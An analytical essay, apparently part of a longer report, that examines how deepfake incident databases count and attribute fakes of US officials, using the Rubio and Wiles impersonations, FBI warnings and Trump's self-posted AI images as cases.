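Like Resemble, the OECD's AI incidents monitor has had trouble with news summaries. It groups news articles into events and uses software to summarize each one. In July 2025, news broke that someone had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style to contact foreign ministers and other officials. The summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonates U.S. Secretary of State to Target Officials* names Antony Blinken as the person imitated, but he had left that post in January.

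The articles listed below are in Japanese. Several have Rubio's name in the headline, but many mention only "the US Secretary of State". A language model trained mostly on text from before 2025 could easily have supplied the name it associated with the title, though this is a guess. Two of the articles have the same headline, but the software classed one as an "incident", meaning that harm had occurred, and the other as a "hazard", meaning that harm might occur.

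The monitor has another page about Rubio from one day earlier, OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate Marco Rubio in Political Scams* (2025), which calls him a senator. It appears to cover the same affair, perhaps along with other fakes. A search of the summaries for Rubio's name would find this page but miss the one about Blinken, which reports a Blinken deepfake that never existed.

What the OECD treats as one event also varies a good deal. One of its pages, *AI Deepfakes Undermine Identity Verification, Fueling Fraud in the U.S* (2026), covers a survey on how well Americans recognise deepfakes, while another, *Trump Administration Uses AI-Generated Deepfakes for Political Disinformation* (2025), covers a long series of posts by Trump and his administration. The OECD labels its summaries as AI-generated and cautions that they aren't its official views, but the entries in Resemble's 2025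 list have no such label.

### How far repeats could change the 156

It would be unfair to judge the Cybernews study by a list from a year earlier, because Cybernews seems to have searched a cleaner version. Resemble announced its deduplicated figures in March 2026, and Cybernews published in April. According to Moore, the database held over 2,000 cases, while a list with one line per news story would by then have been well over 3,000 lines long, since Resemble drew on 3,253 stories for 2025 alone.

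A smaller sign that Resemble had edited the list is its starting date. Moore gives 11 March 2024, but the oldest entry in the April 2025 copy, about scammers who cloned the voice of a Brooklyn man's mother, is from 7 March. Resemble must have removed, merged or redated that entry, unless Moore received the wrong date. Cybernews may also have removed repeats.

Resemble's figures suggest that some duplicates remained. The December 2026 page shows about 1,600 incidents for the past year, up 57 percent, which implies only about 1,000 for the year before. Yet Resemble had reported 1,567 for 2025. The two periods differ by a few weeks, but those weeks could hardly account for a gap of more than 500 incidents. Resemble seems to have kept merging, deleting or redating cases from 2025 after announcing that it had removed the duplicates, and probably after Cybernews had done its search.

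The other reason is the figures for Rubio and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Resemble's report for the third quarter of 2025 lists 10 incidents for him and 7 for her. The Rubio voice messages and the jeans video that fooled Chris Cuomo were both from that quarter, and both were widely reported. If Resemble's figures counted news stories, merging should have reduced them to a few incidents each. But Cybernews found 13 for Rubio and 9 for Ocasio-Cortez over the whole two years.

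The April 2025 copy has no entry for Rubio and only one that mentions Ocasio-Cortez. If the fakes counted for these two were all separate, nearly all of them would have to date from the last year of the period, unless Resemble later added older cases. That is possible because AI video became much easier to make during that year. But the figures would look the same if Cybernews had counted ten stories about one impersonation as ten incidents.

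Removing repeats would not plausibly change Trump's first place, since Rubio could overtake him only if 78 of Trump's 90 instances were repeats and none of Rubio's were. The order below Trump is much less certain. Rubio leads Vance by 13 to 12, so removing two repeats from Rubio's count and none from Vance's would put Vance second.

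## Who the target of a deepfake is

Merging duplicate entries shows how many incidents there were, but not who the target of each one was. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering group Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI fakes of several colleagues, including the chief financial officer, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million. The fraudsters had imitated the officer, deceived the employee and taken the company's money, so one could reasonably call any of the three the target. Resemble AI's April 2025 list gives Arup as the target in one entry and the employee in another, which is almost certainly about the same fraud.

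A deepfake can involve three roles. The person depicted is the one whose face or voice the maker imitates. The person deceived is the one the maker wants to fool. The person harmed is whoever ends up worse off, for example by losing money or reputation.

One person can fill two of these roles. Eric Eiswert, a school principal near Baltimore, received death threats and had to go on leave after a fake recording of him making racist and antisemitic remarks spread widely. He was both the person depicted and the person harmed, while those who believed the recording were the people deceived. A role can also be empty, as when a parody isn't meant to deceive anyone.

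Press coverage of the Cybernews count mixes up the people depicted in deepfakes and the people the deepfakes are meant to fool. The headline in Compare the Cloud refers to deepfakes "of" serving officials, which suggests the people depicted, but the article describes incidents "targeting" officials, which could include officials whom somebody tried to fool. The distinction matters mainly for impostor calls, where an official can be either the person imitated or the person called. Resemble's entries for the fake call to Senator Ben Cardin list Cardin as the target, although the caller was imitating Ukraine's former foreign minister. If Cardin had stayed in the Senate, a search for his name would have counted him as a "deepfaked" official even though nobody had faked him.

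### The messages from a fake Rubio

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". The name was not a working email address, according to Security Management's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice*.

The impostor then contacted at least five people outside the State Department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them got voicemails on Signal, and one got an invitation by text to talk on Signal. The State Department described the impersonation in a cable of 3 July to all its embassies and consulates, and The Washington Post first reported it five days later. The department thought the impostor had used AI for both the texts and the voice, probably "with the goal of gaining access to information or accounts", according to CBS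 News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

This case counts as a deepfake only because of the voicemails. A typed message doesn't reproduce anyone's face or voice, even if a language model wrote it in Rubio's style.

Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI*, found no public evidence that any of the recipients had fallen for the messages. The department saw "no direct cyber threat" to itself, according to Capital Brief, which makes sense, since all the known recipients worked elsewhere. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Goldman that the attempt failed because it "missed the right moment of human vulnerability", not because the impostor had done poor work. Her explanation is a guess, since none of the five recipients has described the messages in public.

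The attempt would have taken little effort. Goldman reports that commercial services need only 15 to 30 seconds of someone's speech to clone their voice, and a Secretary of State speaks in public almost every day. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told the Post that this kind of operation doesn't take a sophisticated actor.

Nobody has publicly identified the impostor, but Cybernews ran the story under the headline *Russian actors suspected of AI deepfakes impersonating US State Secretary Marco Rubio* (2025). The headline seems to misread the cable, which covered "two distinct campaigns" (Hansler, *Someone using AI to impersonate Marco Rubio contacted at least five people*). CBS News calls them "separate and unrelated". In the campaign that didn't involve Rubio, hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service wrote to think tank scholars, activists, journalists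 and former officials, and tried to get them to connect an outside application to their Gmail accounts. The hackers posed as a State Department official who didn't exist, so they weren't depicting a real person.

In the Signal case, Rubio was the person depicted, and the five recipients were the people the impostor tried to deceive. No one is known to have been harmed, unless one counts the trouble Rubio's department had to take. The OECD summary describes the fakes as impersonating Rubio and "targeting officials", so its targets are the recipients. Cybernews presumably counted the case under Rubio.

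It had little choice, because the cable didn't identify the recipients, as Fortune (2025) notes. (Fortune describes the member of Congress as a senator, but the cable doesn't specify this.) News reports of impostor cases commonly name the famous person being impersonated, while the people contacted have good reasons to stay anonymous. A list that relies on news reports will therefore tend to treat the person depicted as the target, even if the compiler has no rule about it.

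An earlier fake of Rubio was aimed at the general public. In it, he appeared to say that he wanted to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, according to an Associated Press article in the Sentinel Colorado. Ukraine's government had to rebut the claim. In a count by person depicted, the Starlink fake and the Signal messages each add one to Rubio's total, though the first was public propaganda or mischief and the second was an attempt to break into private accounts.

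### The calls from a fake Susie Wiles

In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that senators, governors and business leaders had received messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone but used another number, according to SecurityWeek, and some recipients heard a voice like hers. The voice may have been AI-generated, but this is less certain than in Rubio's case. Trump told reporters that "they breached the phone" and that nobody could impersonate her. According to the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*, FBI officials told the White House that they didn't suspect a foreign country but were still trying to work out the purpose.

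Wiles was a sensible person to impersonate because a call from her would surprise a senator less than a call from Trump himself. Collins and Treene, in *FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump’s most powerful advisers*, describe her as often in touch with lawmakers who need to reach the president. An impostor who wants to fool a particular recipient needs to pose as someone the recipient might expect to hear from, and that isn't always the most famous person available.

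One recipient, Senator Rick Scott of Florida, has said publicly that he got a call from someone who sounded like Wiles. "It took me a second to realize ..." he said, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Marco Rubio deepfake scam underscores the ‘explosion’ of AI voice impersonation*. He then told Wiles about the call.

How much this case would add to the Cybernews count depends on whether deepfakes are counted by the person depicted or the person deceived. If Cybernews searched only for the 15 department heads, as its figures suggest, Wiles was not among the 602 officials, and her impersonation would add nothing to a count by person depicted. A count by person deceived would include one instance for Scott and one for every other senator and governor who answered.

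The impersonations continued in August 2026, when Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, reportedly exchanged messages with someone posing as Wiles, according to WDBO's *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026). An official said the exchange was unrelated to any hack of her devices, according to Hallas's *UK prime minister mistakenly texts Susie Wiles impersonator* (2026). If the two exchanged only texts, this was not a deepfake, though the impostor apparently had more success with a head of government than the Rubio voicemails had with anyone. Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff in November, according to WPTF's *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026).

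### The FBI's warnings

The Rubio and Wiles cases are part of a wider pattern. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been posing as senior US officials since April, using texts and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the recipients were current or former senior officials, or people who knew them.

The impostor builds rapport and then sends a link, supposedly to continue the conversation on another platform. The link can give the impostor access to the recipient's account and to a list of contacts who trust the recipient. The impostor can then pose as one of those contacts or use their details to approach another official. Someone who has been deceived can therefore be imitated later.

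In December the bureau moved the starting date back to 2023, in the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). It added members of Congress, state officials and Cabinet-level officials to those imitated, and relatives and personal acquaintances to those approached. The impostors typically open with a subject the recipient knows well and ask almost at once to move to an encrypted app. There they may offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. The requests that follow include:

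- an authentication code that lets the impostor copy the recipient's contact list;
- a copy of a passport or other personal documents;
- a transfer of money to a bank abroad;
- an introduction to someone the recipient knows.

The FBI does not name the impostors or the officials they imitated, and it does not give the number of victims. CyberScoop's report on the update also describes the impostors as unknown. A campaign like this could involve hundreds of calls over three years and still add only a few entries to a database that depends on published stories.

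Officials can be the targets of an attack without being depicted in a deepfake. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (March 2026), a warning from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described how Russian intelligence services had broken into thousands of accounts on messaging apps, especially Signal. They were after officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists, and one of their main methods was to pose as the app's support service and ask for a verification code. These support messages depicted nobody and required no deepfake.

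In July, the FBI warned about AI videos on social media in which "a senior FBI leader" urges fraud victims to report the crime on a website that copies the bureau's real complaint page. The site collects the visitor's name, phone number, email address and estimated loss, with a promise that someone will be in touch. The people deceived have already lost money to other criminals. The FBI doesn't name the leader depicted, and an FBI director would not be on a list of department heads in any case.

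The FBI received 17,300 complaints about people posing as government officials or agencies in 2024 and 32,500 in 2025, with losses of roughly $800 million in 2025, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*. Many of these cases involved no AI and no particular official, so one can't compare them directly with the 156 deepfakes. But the complaints come from people whom someone tried to deceive, so they give some idea of how many people are targeted.

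### Coins sold with Trump's face

The clearest fraud among the Trump deepfakes in the April 2025 list used AI videos of him and Elon Musk to sell "Golden Eagles" coins to their supporters. One buyer spent $2,500, believing he could exchange each coin for $110,000. The coins were nickel. Resemble lists the target as "Supporters of Donald Trump and Elon Musk".

That is a sensible description of the people deceived, who were also the people harmed. Trump was only the person depicted. The sellers needed his supporters to keep trusting him, though the fraud arguably hurt him too, since a cheated supporter might blame him. By contrast, a fake that shows a politician saying something disgraceful succeeds when viewers think less of the politician.

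Resemble didn't apply this reading to every fraud. When scammers used fakes of Musk to sell investments, it listed Musk as the target in one entry and a man who had lost £3,250 in another. It probably listed whoever the news article focused on, which would be the victim in a story about one person's loss and the celebrity in a story about a wave of scams.

The losses suggest that this type of fraud matters more than its place in a list of politicians would indicate. Goldman cites a study by Surfshark, the VPN company with ties to Cybernews's owners, which put total losses from deepfake fraud at $897 million by mid-2025, including $401 million from fakes of public figures promoting fraudulent investments. Trump's face seems to be popular for this kind of fraud. *Donald Trump tops list of most 'Deepfaked Celebrities'* (Batey, 2026), an article about fake adverts, puts him first, but it comes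 from a television news site and is weak evidence for a ranking.

### A threat addressed to Putin

The "make peace or die" fake, in which Trump seems to threaten Vladimir Putin, fits the three roles less neatly. Its Ukrainian makers posted it on Telegram, where it initially passed as genuine, and some news outlets presented it as real. The makers later admitted they had wanted to demoralise Russians. The fake depicted Trump and deceived Russians, including the lawmaker who complained about Trump's scare tactics. It is hard to say whether anyone was harmed. Trump might have been, if the Russian government had taken the threat as American policy.

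Resemble lists Putin as the target, though he doesn't speak in the fake and there is no sign that he believed it. Trump appears to be threatening him. People ordinarily call the person being threatened the target, but this use gives the column a fourth meaning, in addition to the person depicted, deceived or harmed.

Other entries use "target" even more loosely. A Spanish party's AI video showed Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez shirtless on a beach and linked the Dominican Republic to corruption. Resemble lists the Dominican Republic as the target. It also lists Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, as the target of a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. Ellison is listed because the video featured in a lawsuit against his state's deepfake law, though nobody had faked him or tried to fool him with it.

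### Trump's entries, counted again

The April 2025 copy is short enough to count by hand. Resemble lists Donald Trump as a target, alone or with others, in seven entries:

- the Chinese videos about his tariffs (5 April);
- a video, passed off as a BBC broadcast, in which he threatens to move all Christian families out of Pakistan (28 March);
- an audio clip in which he renames Washington, D.C., the "District of America" (21 March);
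- the "Temu Zelenskiy" video (18 March);
- the video of politicians in unlikely scenes that Mark Cuban shared (15 March);
- the fight in the Oval Office (28 February);
- a satirical video in which he bans Indian customer service workers (27 February).

The tariff videos contain no imitation of Trump, so six of the seven depict him. Another six entries concern fakes that depict him, but Resemble lists a different target for each:

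| Date | What the fake shows | Listed target |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Gaza as a luxury resort with a golden statue of Trump, in a video that Trump shared himself | Palestinians, Hamas and opponents of his Gaza plan |
| 24 February | Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet, on televisions at the US housing department | The department's employees |
| 12 February | Trump threatening Putin (video) | Vladimir Putin |
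| 3 February | Trump threatening Putin (audio) | Vladimir Putin |
| 3 February | Trump and Musk promoting Golden Eagles coins | Supporters of Trump and Musk |
| 3 January | Trump making demands of two African countries | Kenya and Nigeria |

The housing department video ran on a loop one Monday morning with the words "LONG LIVE THE REAL KING". It was a protest at Trump's expense, and it is hard to imagine that any employee thought it was genuine. Resemble AI's *Deepfake Incident Report* (2025), which covers April to June although the video dates from February, treats the case as a security breach at a government building. That would make the department the victim, though most people would probably say the target was Trump.

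Trump's total therefore depends on the role:

| Basis of the count | Trump's total |
|---|---|
| Resemble lists him as a target | 7 |
| The fake depicts him | 12 |
| The fake depicts him, with the two Putin entries merged | 11 |
| Someone used the fake to deceive him | 0 |

The count of 12 could also be 11 or 13. It includes the Gaza entry, where the only mention of Trump is a statue of him, and excludes the Chinese video of a garment factory, which has his portrait in the background. The fakes that harmed Trump can't be counted in the same way, because the descriptions seldom cover a fake's effect on him, if it had any.

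Counting by listed target rather than by person depicted changes some politicians' totals more than others. JD Vance has three entries either way. Joe Biden's voice features in 11 entries, nearly all about the New Hampshire robocall, but Resemble usually lists the voters as the target and names Biden as one in only two. Trump therefore leads Biden by 7 to 2 by listed target, but only by 12 to 11 by depiction. Merging repeat entries reduces Biden's 11 depictions to a single incident.

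A text search for "Donald Trump" gives different numbers again. The name appears in the target column of nine entries, because the search also finds the coin buyers and a fake recording of Donald Trump Jr. It appears somewhere in 16 entries, four of which don't depict the president. One of those four is about a clone of the broadcaster David Attenborough's voice, which somebody used to narrate videos about Trump.

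Cybernews worked from a later and larger version of the list, so these proportions may not hold for the 90 instances it counted for Trump. It probably missed some fakes of him if it relied on the target listed in each entry, or included some fakes of other people if it searched whole entries and nobody read the results.

Frauds are the most likely to be left out. Of the 12 entries that depict Trump, only the one about the coins describes an attempt to take money, and Resemble lists the buyers as its target. The seven entries that list Trump himself as the target are propaganda, satire and false news.

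## When the official publishes the fake himself

Resemble AI's April 2025 list has 12 entries that depict Trump, and one of them is about a video he published himself, which shows Gaza as a luxury resort. The video is a self-posted fake, meaning AI-made media that shows an official and is published by that official or their office.

Cybernews seems to have known about such posts. Tampa Free Press, citing the study, reports that Trump often shares deepfakes of himself. None of the press accounts gives a number, so how many of his 90 he posted himself is unknown. It is probably at least two, since the article's examples are the pope picture and the "TRUMP 2028" picture.

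The database has no simple way to separate these cases. The April 2025 copy of Resemble AI's database has no column for who published a fake, and the categories in the newer version, Resemble AI's *Threat Intelligence*, don't show it either. Somebody would have to read the 90 entries to pick out Trump's own posts.

### How often Trump posts AI images

PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, reviewed Trump's account on Truth Social, his own social network, from his inauguration in January 2025 to late October. In *The AI president*, Tuquero (2025) reported that 36 posts used AI. The White House account on X had at least 14 more. Tuquero doesn't explain how PolitiFact searched the account or how it decided that AI had made a picture. The article's source list gives dates for 20 of Trump's posts, so a reader could check roughly half of the total.

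Of the 36 posts, 21 flattered Trump or his administration, 12 attacked his opponents and three promoted his position on an issue. One of those three, from May, showed the Statue of Liberty with a sign around its neck reading "gift from a foreign nation". Critics were objecting at the time to Trump's acceptance of a luxury jet from Qatar.

Not all of the 36 posts are deepfakes of Trump. The statue imitates nobody, a picture of Trump firing the chair of the Federal Reserve is a cartoon, and one video shows his budget director, Russ Vought, as the Grim Reaper.

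The Financial Times did a similar count for 2026, which The Irish Times republished as *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026). The count was at least 75 AI posts among more than 2,700 on Trump's account by late May. Eight were from April and 57 from the first three weeks of May, which leaves ten for January to March. The Financial Times used a cautious method and expected to have missed some.

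Trump kept posting AI pictures. On 26 July he published more than 40 within hours, including one of himself on top of an Iranian oil tanker, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026). Raw Story is hostile to Trump, but anyone can check the number against his account.

| Period | Account | AI posts | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January–23 October 2025 | Trump, Truth Social | 36 | PolitiFact |
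| 20 January–23 October 2025 | White House, X | at least 14 | PolitiFact |
| January–March 2026 | Trump, Truth Social | about 10 | Financial Times |
| April 2026 | Trump, Truth Social | 8 | Financial Times |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Trump, Truth Social | 57 | Financial Times |
| 26 July 2026 | Trump, Truth Social | more than 40 | Raw Story |

Cybernews published its count in April 2026, so it doesn't include the surge in May. The two tallies of Trump's account total 54 posts through the end of April, but they miss the last ten weeks of 2025 and the whole 2024 campaign. Self-posted fakes could therefore make up a large part of the 90. However, some of the 54 don't show Trump, others may never have made the news, and an article about a dozen posts might have produced only one entry.

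### From the Gaza video to "Trump 2028"

Trump posted the Gaza video on 25 February 2025. It shows money falling from the sky and buildings with his name in gold. The video advertises his proposal to redevelop the territory, and it is hard to see how anyone could mistake it for real footage.

On 2 May, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died, Trump's account published an AI picture of him in papal robes, and the White House account reposted it. Trump had already joked to reporters that he would like to be pope. When a reporter mentioned that some Catholics were offended by the picture, Trump replied, "They can't take a joke?" He also insisted that he had nothing to do with it and that "somebody did it in fun", as Tuquero reports.

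Barack Obama had not been arrested, but on 20 July Trump posted a video in which agents handcuff him and drag him away while Trump looks on, smiling. About an hour later he posted a second video, of men in suits standing handcuffed in front of the Capitol with their backs to the camera.

Trump posted the video of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, on 29 September, when Congress was deadlocked over the budget and a government shutdown was close. The video adds a sombrero, a handlebar moustache and mariachi music to footage of Jeffries, and Senator Chuck Schumer, standing beside him, appears to say that nobody likes Democrats. The joke relies on the false claim that Democrats wanted a shutdown to give free healthcare to immigrants in the country illegally. Users reshared the post 19,400 times, more than any other AI post on Trump's account since he returned to office. Ars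 Technica's *The AI slop drops right from the top* (2025) called the video a vulgar deepfake and argued that senior elected officials have a special duty to use AI responsibly.

Schumer's part of the video is clearly a deepfake, because it has him saying things he never said. Jeffries's part is harder to classify, since the sombrero and moustache look like decoration and few viewers would think he had worn them.

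The "Trump 2028" picture appeared on 28 November 2025, a year earlier than the date in Tampa Free Press. Firstpost's *Trump fuels 2028 buzz with AI image hinting at third term bid* (2025) gives the 2025 date. AlterNet's *Trump teases 2028 run with new slogan* places the post on a Friday afternoon, which matches that date. In the picture, an older-looking, silver-haired Trump holds a campaign sign with the words "Trump 2028, Yes!" The Constitution doesn't allow him a third term, as he had recently seemed to accept.

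### The photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

In January 2026, the month federal immigration officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis, authorities arrested civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the arrest. The White House then posted a version altered to show her crying.

Unlike the papal robes and the sombrero, the altered picture looks like an ordinary news photograph. It shows a real event and changes only her reaction. A viewer would have no reason to doubt it without seeing the original, which was available only because Noem had already published it.

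When people objected, Kaelan Dorr, the White House's deputy communications director, replied on X that the "memes will continue", according to *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026). The White House had used the phrase before, in a post on 20 July 2025, the same day as the fake video of Obama's arrest. By then it had already argued that nothing in the Constitution forbids "banger memes".

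David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the picture a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke, like the earlier cartoons. He found its purpose "much more ambiguous" than the cartoons'. That seems right, because a meme normally depends on the audience recognising the alteration, and this picture showed no visible sign of one.

Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, said that people who spend all their time online would recognize a meme at once. Their grandparents might not understand it but would ask about it "because it looks real". Henry saw this as an advantage, since questions and angry reactions help a post spread.

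### The argument from consent

A simple argument for leaving Trump's self-posted fakes out of the count is that a deepfake targets someone only if that person hasn't consented to it. Trump consented to the pictures of himself that he published, so they didn't target him and don't belong in a count of deepfakes that target officials.

The first premise fits most of the cases people worry about. Marco Rubio didn't agree to the fake voice messages sent in his name, and Amy Klobuchar didn't agree to the fake vulgar speech about jeans. The BBC journalist who cloned her own voice for a security test did consent, so she was not the target of a deepfake.

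As a general rule, though, the premise is too strong, because people can agree to be targets. A boxer agrees to face punches, and a politician may agree to appear at a comedy roast. But in both cases someone else throws the punches or tells the jokes. The weaker premise that a target must be targeted by someone else is enough here, because nobody else is targeting Trump when he publishes a flattering picture of himself.

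A fake that an official posts of himself isn't an attack on him, even if it backfires. In April 2026 Trump posted an AI picture of himself as a figure resembling Jesus, which angered some of his most prominent allies on the religious right. He said it was "supposed to be me as a doctor". The post may well have lost him some goodwill.

The second premise, that Trump consented, is less certain. The Irish Times says it is unclear how much of the account Trump writes or posts himself. His assistant Natalie Harp often brings him printed drafts, some of them copied from other accounts. Questions about her role came up again after a burst of 61 AI pictures, which the German site news.de covered in *Donald Trump*. Trump denied any part in the pope picture.

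Much of the material also comes from strangers. Social media reshares made up just under a quarter of Trump's posts in the first four months of 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026), and many of the videos and memes were made by amateurs or AI. A stranger who makes a video of Trump usually hasn't asked him first, so if Trump later shares it, he is approving it after the fact.

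Approval after the fact is probably enough for most of these posts. Trump chose to let other people use his account, he defended the pope picture in public, and the White House described Truth Social as a place where he "communicates directly and authentically". It would be odd for him to claim that the pictures targeted him. But if a stranger made a fake to mock Trump, it would still have targeted him, even if he later shared it because he missed the joke or enjoyed it.

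The argument therefore works for most pictures of Trump alone and looking good. It is a reason to leave them off a list of deepfakes "targeting" officials, but not off a list of deepfakes "of" officials.

### Viewers who believe a self-posted fake

Trump can consent only for himself, not for the people who see the picture. One objection to the argument is that they may be misled whether or not he agreed to it.

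Two news agencies disagree about whether the AI images of Trump deceive people. *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him. We keep clicking*, an Associated Press article published by AM 920 The Answer, calls the portraits "not deceptive but self-evident in their fictitiousness". *Trump deepfakes glorify himself, trash rivals*, an AFP article published by The Standard, reports that the imagery has deceived social media users, some of whom asked in the comments whether it was authentic.

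AFP's evidence is fairly weak. A person who asks whether a picture is authentic has doubts about it, which isn't the same as believing it. The OECD monitor classes Trump's posts as an incident that harmed the general public, but this adds little because nearly all the articles on its page are copies or translations of the same AFP story.

Still, the Associated Press's description fits some pictures better than others. Everyone knows that Trump isn't the pope, although a viewer might think he had dressed up for a photograph. He could easily have held up the sign in the "Trump 2028" picture. But a viewer who took that picture for a photograph would be wrong only about how the picture was made, not about Trump's willingness to publish the slogan.

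The "medbed" video is much harder to excuse. On 27 September 2025 Trump's account shared a fake Fox News segment in which he appeared to promote medbeds, the imaginary disease-curing hospital beds of a conspiracy theory. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Trump Spreads MedBed Conspiracy Theory* (2025) reports that the fake also showed his daughter-in-law Lara Trump and misled viewers. His account later deleted the video. When asked what Trump had meant to communicate, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said he likes to share memes and videos he sees other people post.

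Anyone who believed this video would have learned something false about medicine from the president's own account. Trump's consent makes that worse, because an ordinary impostor can't post to that account. It is unclear what he consented to. If he watched the video, he must have known that he had never recorded the segment, but Leavitt's answer doesn't make clear whether he watched it.

An official source can make even a harmless fake convincing. In May 2026 a Thai police station published an AI picture of its officers in sequined dresses around a drug suspect. The station's social media administrator wanted to create "a friendlier image". The Daily Star, the Telegraph, the Sun and the New York Post ran the picture as real, as Ahmed recounts in Resemble's weekly column. He classes the picture as an "Attack", so Resemble evidently uses that label even when the fake has no hostile motive and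 comes from an insider.

This objection is a good reason to keep self-posted fakes in a database of deepfakes, but it doesn't show that Trump was their target. If the medbed video had a target, it was the people who saw it on Trump's account.

### People who never agreed

The other objection is that many of the posts show people who did not consent. Trump's consent doesn't change what a video does to Obama or Jeffries. A third of the posts in PolitiFact's review attacked opponents. These also included a video of Nancy Pelosi appearing to complain that she could no longer get insider information, and a picture of Senator Adam Schiff in handcuffs.

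In February 2026 Trump posted a video about the 2020 election that ended with a racist clip of Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. He deleted it, said he "didn't see the whole thing" and refused to apologise. By May his posts had also shown Obama and Joe Biden bathing in sewage and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois surrounded by fast food, according to Mediaite's *Trump Has Averaged a Whopping 19 Truth Social Posts a Day* (2026). Analysts in AFP's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* (2026) see the growing number of these posts as an attempt to dominate public attention before the midterm elections.

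Fakes that officials post of themselves can also show people outside politics. In a video from the summer of 2026, Trump plays a doctor who treats celebrities for "Trump Derangement Syndrome", and Robert De Niro and Julia Roberts appear to give testimonials. OECD's *Trump Shares AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targeting Celebrities* (2026) objects specifically that they hadn't consented. The video is therefore both a fake that Trump posted of himself and an unwanted deepfake of De Niro and Roberts.

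These posts belong in a count of deepfakes, but under the names of the people they depict. Cybernews looked only for serving officials, which produces some strange results if it counted by person depicted:

| Post | Date | Whose total it would raise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza resort | 25 February 2025 | Trump |
| Trump as pope | 2 May 2025 | Trump |
| Arrest of Obama | 20 July 2025 | Trump |
| Medbed segment | 27 September 2025 | Trump |
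| Jeffries in a sombrero | 29 September 2025 | Jeffries and Schumer |
| "Trump 2028" | 28 November 2025 | Trump |
| Levy Armstrong in tears | January 2026 | Nobody |

The arrest video would count as a deepfake of Trump, who posted it and is smiling in it, but not of Obama, who left office in 2017. The altered photograph of Levy Armstrong would not add to any official's total, because she holds no office.

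Searching the descriptions for names could make this worse, because a deepfake could be counted as targeting Trump simply because he posted it. In May 2026 Ahmed recorded another "Attack", an AI picture Trump had posted of Obama, the former FBI director James Comey and six others in prison jumpsuits. None of the eight was a serving official, but a name search could still count the picture as a deepfake of Trump. It came too late for the Cybernews count, but the Jeffries video and the picture of Schiff came early enough.

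Resemble could prevent the mistake by recording who published each fake. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, already makes a related distinction. Its page *Donald Trump* has a separate heading for incidents that harmed him.

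## What "most-deepfaked" measures

Trump would almost certainly still come first if his 90 instances excluded the duplicates, the pictures he posted of himself and the videos that don't imitate him, because Rubio would overtake him only after 78 deletions.

Trump's share of the total is much less secure. In Moore's headline, he accounts for "over half of cases". The other 22 officials have 66 instances in total, so removing 24 of Trump's would leave him with exactly half.

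| Struck from Trump's 90 | Trump's remainder | New total | Trump's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 156 | 58% |
| 24 | 66 | 132 | 50% |
| 45 | 45 | 111 | 41% |
| 60 | 30 | 96 | 31% |
| 77 | 13 | 79 | 16% |

The April 2025 copy of Resemble's list gives a rough idea of how many instances might need to be removed. Of the 12 entries that depict Trump, one repeats another and one is the Gaza video he posted himself. Removing the same proportion of his 90 instances would take out 15 and leave him with 75 of 141, or 53 percent. The actual number to remove could well be larger, because Trump posted many more AI images after that copy was made.

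All this assumes that cases are removed only from Trump's count. If every official's count is inflated to the same degree, his share doesn't change. Halving all the counts, for example, would give him 45 of 78, still 58 percent. His share is too high only if a larger proportion of his cases don't belong in the count than of the other officials' cases. Rubio's and Ocasio-Cortez's totals may contain many repeats.

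### Rivals who had left office

The 602 officials apparently include neither Joe Biden nor Kamala Harris, Trump's opponents in the 2024 general election campaign. An earlier count from much the same data shows how much their absence matters. *Deepfake statistics in early 2025* (2025), by the VPN company Surfshark, combined Resemble's list with the AI Incident Database and counted deepfakes since 2017 of politicians from any country, in or out of office. Trump came first with 25 of 143 cases, or about 17 percent. Biden had 20, Harris six and Volodymyr Zelenskyy four.

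Biden was therefore close behind Trump in a count that included him. His 20 probably include many reports of a single event, the New Hampshire robocall, so merging repeats would lower his count more than Trump's. Even so, most of the difference between 17 and 58 percent need not reflect any change in what forgers were doing, because Trump's share rises automatically when Biden, Harris and every foreign politician are excluded.

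Surfshark's figure also suggests that most of Trump's 90 instances date from his second term. If he had only 25 by the end of March 2025, at least 65 came later. The ranking would then mostly describe the first year or so of that term, although the headline period is two years. This isn't certain, because the databases also add old cases. Surfshark counted 150 incidents for 2024 in its first study but 399 in *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026), for which it added a third database, the OECD's.

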